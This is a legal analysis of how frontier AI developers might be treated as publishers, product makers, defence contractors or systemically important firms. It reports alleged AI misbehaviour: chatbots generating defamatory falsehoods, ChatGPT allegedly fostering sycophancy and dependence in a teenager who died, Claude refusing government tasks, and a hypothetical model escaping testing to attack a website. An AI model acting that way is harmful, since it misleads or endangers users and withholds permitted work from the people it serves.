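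Actual malice is the most difficult element, because it depends on what the publisher knew, and nobody at Google read the statements before users did. Starbuck says he warned the company. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that his complaint describes emails to Google's engineers, letters to its lawyers, and a reply from an employee who said she had tried to help, failed, and was resigning. A publisher that repeats an accusation after learning it is false looks reckless. Google could have blocked answers about Starbuck, but that would also have removed true statements.

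Starbuck also argues that the chatbot's own output about Google is evidence of the company's state of mind, a theory Calvert (2026) calls "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. That output is a poor basis for a finding of malice, because a chatbot that generates false claims about crimes can also generate false claims about its maker's motives.

Claimants in England would face different obstacles. English law does not require a public figure to prove malice, and the defendant has to prove that a statement is true. However, the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Tedone thinks this is hard to show if one user saw an answer and doubted it, and she notes that English courts have not yet decided who, if anyone, publishes an AI-generated statement. A claimant might therefore lose in both countries if only one user saw the false answer.

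### Deaths and injuries

Product liability has been more useful to families of people who died. In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using Character.AI, an app that lets users talk with invented characters. He became attached to several based on *Game of Thrones*. He grew withdrawn, and his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after an exchange with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

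In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character Technologies said it offered a service. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks, having no way to report problems, and programming characters to stutter and to appear to type like people. She relied partly on a Florida decision that treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a claim that it had distracted a driver.

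Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided wrongdoing to proceed at that stage, because Google had provided cloud computing adapted to the needs of Character Technologies. Other companies that provide customised computing or model access to a risky application could face similar claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never produced a verdict. The ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers can cite its reasoning in later cases.

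*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar claims against a frontier developer. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that OpenAI designed the model to agree with users and encourage emotional dependence, that it cut safety testing short to launch ahead of Google, and that its systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm without ending the conversations. In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing the death. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had broken its terms of use. California product law weakens this last defence, because *Fluor* requires a maker to anticipate some misuse, and it is easy to anticipate that a teenager will ignore the terms of use.

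Conway's division between the app and its ideas will be harder to apply to these claims. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. A tendency to agree with the user comes from training, but a jury can observe it only in the words the model produced. A workable test would be to ask what change would have prevented the harm. The claim concerns design if the developer could have prevented the harm by ending the session, alerting a parent or stopping the model from posing as a person, and expression if the only remedy is to keep an idea away from adults.

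The victims in the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University were third parties rather than users. A gunman killed two people there in April 2025, and the widow of one of them says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

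Treating ChatGPT as a product would help the widow in one respect, because Florida extends strict liability to bystanders whom a defective product foreseeably injures. But courts are often reluctant to hold a maker liable for a customer's deliberate crime. Under publisher law, she would probably need to show that OpenAI meant to help with the crime. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, after a murderer followed it. For the purposes of that case, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI's usage policy forbids criminal use, so the widow's better argument is that a safer design would have detected that the conversation was dangerous.

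### Whose speech it might be

A developer that wants First Amendment protection for its model's output has to explain whose right is at stake. Character Technologies accepted that a chatbot has no rights, which leaves three possibilities.

The developer may argue that the model's output is the developer's own speech because its training choices are like the content standards that *Moody v. NetChoice* protects. Judge Conway was not convinced at that stage, and thought Character.AI's output was closer to Justice Barrett's example of a company that lets a language model make a decision.

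The user may be the speaker. If a campaigner asks a model to draft a leaflet and then prints it, a ban on the leaflet restricts the campaigner's speech, whatever software produced the draft. This argument is strong for writing and editing tools, but it gives little help to a developer whose model told a user something harmful.

The last possibility is a listener's right to receive information, which needs no human author. In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was at so early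 a stage. She wrote that the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining what made them alike.

Free speech advocates criticized this part of the ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, ridiculed the demand to explain why words from a language model are speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called it unfortunate that chatbot output might not be speech. FIRE, a free speech group, backed the company's attempt at an early appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) described AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information. These critics can point to the Supreme Court's 2011 decision protecting video games, because it rested on the games' use of familiar devices such as characters and dialogue, which make up nearly all of Character.AI.

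The opposing argument is that output is the behaviour of a machine. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told Conway that a language model generates text statistically, without human intent or expressive purpose. It added that copyright law already excludes work with no human author. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, presented the central issue as whether the model was a defective product.

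The copyright comparison is not persuasive, because copyright rewards authors while the First Amendment also protects readers. If output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and the lack of a human author would hardly make that acceptable. The broadest version of the speech argument also goes too far, because aeronautical charts communicate information, and courts still held Jeppesen liable without treating its charts as protected opinion. Much output should sensibly count as speech when the government objects to its message, but a developer can still be liable for an unsafe design.

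### Testing, disclosure and content rules

Whether model output counts as a product or as speech would affect regulation as well as private lawsuits. If models are ordinary products, a legislature can require tests before release, as it does for cars and medicines, and courts will usually ask only whether the rule is rational. If output is speech, a developer can compare a ban on untested models to the licensing of books, a prior restraint on speech that American courts presume is unconstitutional. A regulator could reply that testing whether a model can break into computers measures an ability and does not suppress an opinion. That reply is weaker for a test of whether a model's answers are politically balanced.

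The legal status of a model's output matters less for disclosure rules, because these rules make the company itself speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. A duty to report security incidents or publish test results should therefore have a good chance of being upheld, whether developers are treated as publishers or product makers. A duty to explain how a model handles contested subjects is more vulnerable. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

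Whether courts treat a model's output as speech or as product behaviour matters most for rules about content. If output were speech, a state that banned assistants from discussing suicide with anyone would face strict scrutiny, meaning it would have to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The ban would probably fail, because it would also block crisis advice. A rule requiring companies to interrupt such conversations and show a helpline number would be easier to defend. If output were merely product behaviour, both rules would probably survive, and so might a requirement that assistants give the government's preferred account of an election. Legislators who favour the product label should consider how the next government might use it.

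### Settling the point by statute

Legislatures can decide that AI is a product without waiting for the courts. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products throughout the United States. Injured people could sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the system, and the federal and state attorneys general could also sue. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability.

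Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Durbin is retiring, so its supporters will need to reintroduce it with another lead sponsor. Even if it passed, the First Amendment would still apply, because Congress cannot remove a book's constitutional protection by defining it as a product in a statute.

A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not affect other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, so OpenAI can still make its main arguments in *Raine*.

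The European Union has gone further by expressly covering software, including AI systems, in its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people will not have to prove fault, and they can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. But the directive's recitals say that information is not a product, so the problem raised by the mushroom guide remains. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled on a similar case, in which an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. National judges will have to decide whether the same advice from a chatbot counts as information or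 as defective software. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for goods and electricity, and the Law Commission has been reviewing how it should treat software.

### Agents and unreleased models

Publisher law concerns harm through words, so it hardly applies when an agent deletes a company's records or breaks into a stranger's website. Product liability covers more of these cases, since a defective agent can injure a bystander just as a defective car can. But most damage from a failed software agent is financial, and American courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law, which does not help the website's owner, who has no contract with the developer.

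Treating developers as publishers or product makers does little to address risks before release. Strict liability in California applies to an article that a manufacturer "places on the market", in the words quoted in *Fluor*. A model that escapes during testing is not on the market, and it may have no readers either. If it attacked a computer, the owner would have to prove negligence or rely on hacking statutes, which generally require that a person intended the intrusion.

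## Defence contractors: procurement, secrecy and compulsion

A defence contractor sells to the military under procurement, security and export rules. A military buyer can inspect its supplier before an injury occurs, whereas publisher and product law mostly apply afterwards. A firm becomes a defence contractor through its contracts, whatever it makes. A company that sells tents to the army is therefore a defence contractor, while a developer whose model could plan an air campaign is not one until it sells to the military or a military supplier.

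### What comes with the contract

Most American military purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, and a supplement for defence. The government can usually cancel a contract for its own convenience, paying for the work done but not for the profit the supplier expected later. If it reimburses a supplier's costs, its auditors can examine the supplier's books. Developers can avoid much of this regulation. A company that sells a commercial product at its market price faces few audits. Most of the purchasing rules also do not apply to an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement that helps the military attract technology firms. Anthropic's first large agreement with the military, in July 2025, took that form.

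A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for one. Officials then investigate its owners, its senior managers and any foreign influence over it, which took 18 months in Anthropic's case. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In November 2025 the military began phasing in a certification scheme under which outside assessors check many of these companies.

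A contractor that misreports its cybersecurity may owe triple the government's losses under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. Agencies can also debar a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, but they must first give it notice and a chance to respond.

### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California, details what followed. In July 2025, Anthropic made a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since that September.

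The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. Both bans were contractual promises, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model or enforce the bans by technical means.

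In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the ban on autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He justified the ban on mass surveillance by arguing that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises the question of why the bans are needed. Mass surveillance is unlawful, and autonomous weapons would probably breach international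 law under current conditions, so a clause limited to lawful uses arguably excludes both already. One answer is that such a clause leaves the Department to judge what is lawful. Another is that the law permits more than people assume. For instance, American agencies have bought personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such data into profiles of millions of people.

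On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26.

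### Could the Defense Production Act reach a model?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. The Act lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The military routinely uses this power by attaching priority ratings to its purchases. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Act protects companies that comply from damages claims by customers whose orders were delayed as a result.

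Using the Act to put the government ahead of other Claude customers would be fairly ordinary, since computing power is scarce and Anthropic already sold the service. An order to supply Claude without the two bans would be harder to defend. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, because it had always applied the bans to military customers. The government could reply that the phrase covers commercial matters such as price, and that a company could otherwise defeat the Act by writing its objections into its standard terms. Courts have had few chances to decide this question.

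An order to retrain the model would be the hardest to defend. A supplier may refuse an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic does not sell a version of Claude trained for autonomous killing. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) adds a constitutional objection based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she disagreed with. Özden argues that the Pentagon's demand would likewise have forced Anthropic to create new models. The objection depends on whether training a model counts as expression, which courts have not settled, and it would not apply if the Pentagon wanted only to delete two sentences from a contract.

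The government can also use the Act to make companies provide information. In 2023 President Biden invoked it in an executive order that required developers to report on the training of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Lin saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The government could partly answer that a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and that this is the worst combination for an army. But that is a better reason to find a second supplier than to call the first one a potential saboteur.

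### Two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on March 3, under two statutes that allow the Department to exclude a "supply chain risk". The label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

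Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways that affected the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts it covers | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
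| Purchases affected | Sensitive national security systems | Information technology more broadly, including products that contain it |
| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond, though an agency can delay this if the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier sues | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

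Section 4713 also creates duties for companies that have no dispute with the government. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that a contractor covered by the relevant clause must make reasonable inquiries into whether it uses the excluded product on a military contract. It must report any use within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. The government conceded in court that under § 3252 a contractor could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a military system. A&O Shearman warns that an aggressive reading of § 4713 might forbid this.

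### The judgment in San Francisco

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. The injunction left the Department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. In August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Her First Amendment ruling depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without that criticism. In his announcement, Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only rationale in the official record, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly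 hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, a day after the formal determination, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft that "we are very close here".

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials cleared the company for classified work and praised its models. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract said. On that theory, accepting the "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented the designation.

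She found little evidence that Anthropic could sabotage anything. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down on military systems. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. By the summer the government had backed away from its claim about hidden access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

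Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which Congress enacted in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global supply chains. The Department's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The statute did not let Hegseth ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. She also found that the Department had denied Anthropic a hearing before acting and had skipped procedural steps. The record did not describe any less intrusive measure that the Department had considered.

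### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case proceeded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

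In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the exclusion. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contractual bans covered an ongoing overseas operation, so the Department could not be sure Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

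Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. He held that the Department had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and giving it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards.

Lin had examined some of the same incidents and given them little weight. In her account, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began with a comment from an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Lin was looking for evidence of bad intent, but the majority was looking for a risk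 of failure, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths whatever the reason for it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about whether Anthropic's conduct falls within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

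This was the closest question in the case. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. In § 4713, "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious insertion, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to other threats. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713 where § 3252 has "adversary", so it may have meant to include suppliers who are not enemies. But a company that states its restrictions openly during negotiations isn't manipulating a product in the usual sense.

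The ruling could affect other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. But the majority relied on more than trained refusals, so a developer that accepts the Department's terms is probably safe, though it may not be if it later has a dispute with the Department.

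On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials support the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

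In the meantime, the military's own ban on Claude remains in force and applies to contractors' work on covered military contracts. Lin's judgment removes the government-wide ban and leaves contractors free to use Claude in unrelated business. The government had already appealed her March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What rival developers accepted

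xAI quickly agreed to supply its model, Grok, without restrictions, according to Lawfare. OpenAI announced a deal for classified use the day after Hegseth's announcement, and claimed three limits of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

Lawfare found the published contract wording much weaker. It restricts autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Hegseth can rewrite the policy. It also rules out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which would allow monitoring with some constraints. If Lawfare's reading is right, OpenAI accepted something close to the "all lawful uses" clause. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

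### A veto or a condition of sale

The military's best argument is about control. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A missile manufacturer doesn't choose the targets. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the bans. If that is accurate, a commander might have to wait for a private company's answer during an attack. Anthropic's board also doesn't answer to voters, who can remove a president for using weapons badly.

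The first argument for the supplier is that no company has to sell to the army. Software companies routinely limit what customers may do with their products, and a developer knows better than its customer where a model is likely to fail. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. A supplier has little freedom to refuse a term if the government can respond by giving it a label that implies sabotage. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes.

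Both arguments are sound as far as they go, and both are compatible with the Department buying from someone else. Even Anthropic did not claim a right to the contract. Subcontracting is the harder issue. If a weapons maker builds Claude into a targeting system, Anthropic's bans could bind the military indirectly, so the Department has a good reason to exclude Claude from the work contractors do for it. It could have done much of this with a contract clause requiring suppliers to use only models that come without such bans. Adding the clause to existing contracts would have taken longer, but the Department would not have had to call anyone a security threat. Banning contractors' dealings with Anthropic that were unrelated to their military work did nothing to make military systems more dependable.

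European governments can exclude suppliers on wider grounds. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement allows a buyer to reject a company that lacks the reliability needed to rule out risks to national security. That ground fits the Department's complaint better than sabotage does. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a supplier on a debarment list for national security reasons, but they must investigate first and the supplier can appeal to a court.

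### Export controls need no contract

Export rules depend on what a company makes, so they can cover a developer that has never sold to the military. The State Department controls exports of weapons and their technical data, and the Commerce Department controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" and may need a licence.

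On June 12, 2026, three months after the military excluded Anthropic, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the requirement as unprecedented because it covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

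Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the action rushed, opaque and legally dubious, since it used export law to keep Americans from using an American model at home. The government can use this power quickly and against a single company, which makes it useful in an emergency. The same features make it a poor basis for permanent supervision, because other developers can't tell from a letter to Anthropic what would get their own models restricted.

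### Supervising the whole company

The rules for defence contractors provide strong security. Officials learn who owns a company, vet its managers and hear about intrusions within days. These rules would make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place an employee at a frontier developer or to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

But the rules mostly apply to government information and work done for the government. If a developer trains a commercial model on computers that hold no military data, most of the 110 security requirements do not apply to those computers. A clearance doesn't require a company to test a commercial model for dangerous abilities, or to tell the military if an agent escapes during such a test and attacks a stranger's website.

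The public learns very little because incident reports go to the Department, and secrecy laws and commercial confidentiality prevent many of them from being published. Even Anthropic received the documents behind its own designation only after it sued. The European Union's AI Act leaves a related gap by exempting systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

This category gives civilian users almost no protection. Procurement law offers no remedy to a family whose child came to harm while using a chatbot, and military sales can weaken product liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. A developer could try this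 defence for a model built to military specifications, but would have much more trouble using it for a consumer assistant, because the government never approved the design.

The Department's ultimate sanction, excluding a developer, also defeats the purpose of supervision. The Department loses most of the influence it had as a customer, while the company goes on training models and selling them to everyone else. The government seems to have recognised this. In April 2026, while the designations were in dispute, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

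### Security as a reason for more regulation

There is a good national security argument for regulating AI companies, although officials who want them to move quickly often say that regulation would help foreign rivals. A stolen model is just as useful to a hostile government if its developer has never sold to the army, so security rules that apply only to defence contractors would leave out companies that also need protection. Security standards for every developer above some level of capability would cover them.

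Nuclear power offers a precedent for licensing. Private American companies have been able to own reactors since 1954, but each operator needs a licence, and the regulator must refuse any licence that would endanger national defence or public health and safety. A similar statute for AI could state its criteria in advance, which neither the June letter nor the federal review of models before release has done. The Washington Examiner suggests that the June order may have made the industry keener on such a law, and notes that Anthropic had long urged governments to take the power to block unsafe models.

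More regulation could also put too much power in a few hands. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases may strengthen a few companies and agencies while the country neglects the weak computer systems that make AI-assisted attacks so dangerous. A licensing law would also need a regulator outside the military's chain of command. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic from government work and to use the Defense Production Act against it. A Secretary of War who also controlled developers' licences could threaten to close a company that refused his terms.

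## Systemically important institutions: supervision against failure

Systemically important institutions, such as large banks, are those whose failure would do wide economic damage. Civilian agencies supervise them, examining the whole company before anything has gone wrong. Neither procurement law nor product liability provides for such supervision of frontier developers. "Systemic risk" here means financial contagion, unlike in the Digital Services Act or the AI Act.

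A developer could go bankrupt, or its service could stop while banks and hospitals depend on it, and either can happen without the other. United Airlines entered bankruptcy in 2002 and kept flying throughout its three-year reorganisation. CrowdStrike, a financially healthy security company, sent out a faulty update in July 2024 that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airports. Anthropic was not bankrupt when an export order led it to switch off two of its models for every customer in June 2026.

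American law on systemically important firms deals mainly with the danger that a company goes bankrupt and cannot repay its creditors, while newer British and European laws deal with the danger of service outages. Each danger needs its own safeguard: money set aside against losses to protect creditors, and backup systems to help customers through an outage.

### The Oversight Council

In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and the US government rescued the insurer AIG. The Federal Reserve had supervised neither company. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and its other nine voting members are the heads of eight financial regulators and an independent insurance expert.

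Section 113 of the Act lets the Council place a "nonbank financial company" under the Federal Reserve's supervision. According to the Council's proposed guidance in the Federal Register (2026), it can do this if the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the company's activities could do so because of their size, concentration or connections with other firms. At least two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree, which means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The company can ask for a hearing first and challenge the decision in court afterwards.

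A designated company has several duties.

- Capital and liquidity. It must fund enough of its business with shareholders' money to absorb losses, and hold enough cash or easily sold assets to pay its short-term debts.
- Stress tests. The company and the Federal Reserve calculate whether it would survive a severe recession or market crash.
- A plan for orderly failure, often called a living will. It describes how the company could go through bankruptcy without disrupting everyone else.
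- Reports and examinations. The Federal Reserve can demand reports under oath and send in examiners.

If the company breaks the rules, the Federal Reserve can act as it would against a bank's parent company. It can order changes, impose fines and remove managers.

Capital rules suit banks because banks operate mostly with borrowed money. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, funded by $92 billion from depositors and lenders and $8 billion from shareholders. If $5 billion of the loans go bad, only the shareholders lose. If $10 billion go bad, the bank owes $2 billion more than it owns, and depositors who suspect this may rush to withdraw. A developer funded mostly by shareholders can lose a great deal before its creditors lose anything, and it has no depositors to start a run.

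A living will would be more useful for AI. A bankrupt developer's most valuable property might be its model weights, and bankruptcy law is designed mainly to get creditors a good price. Export controls and foreign investment rules would restrict some buyers, but nobody would have decided in advance who should guard the weights or keep the model running while customers found a replacement. A developer could use a living will to settle both questions and explain how it would fund the work.

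### Why developers fall outside section 113

The Council can designate only companies that are "predominantly engaged in financial activities". The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines this as earning at least 85% of revenue from financial activities, or having at least 85% of assets related to them. These activities include lending, insurance and investment advice, but not selling ordinary chatbot subscriptions or selling model access to a software company.

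The Federal Reserve's detailed rule, *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (eCFR, 2013), also counts processing "financial, banking or economic" data as a financial activity, so some of what banks pay a developer might be financial revenue. That revenue would have to make up 85% of the developer's total, which is implausible for a company that also sells coding tools and consumer subscriptions.

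Oddly, a developer could pass the asset test because it had just raised money. The rule ignores cash but treats cash equivalents, such as very short-term Treasury bills, as financial assets, and it presumes that customers' unpaid bills are financial assets too. A developer that rents all its computing power and has just raised money from investors might hold $70 billion of cash equivalents, $5 billion of unpaid bills and $10 billion of everything else. Its financial assets would then be $75 billion out of $85 billion, or 88%. It would technically pass the test until it spent the money, which it could do by buying a data centre. The Council would still have to show a threat to financial stability.

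Congress also let the Council subject a company's financial activities alone to supervision if the company arranges its affairs to escape the Act. The Federal Reserve may then require the company to put those activities in a separate holding company, according to the text on Counsel Stack. This might cover a developer that built a large payments business inside its assistant to avoid supervision, but it would not cover one that isn't a financial company, even if many banks rely on its models.

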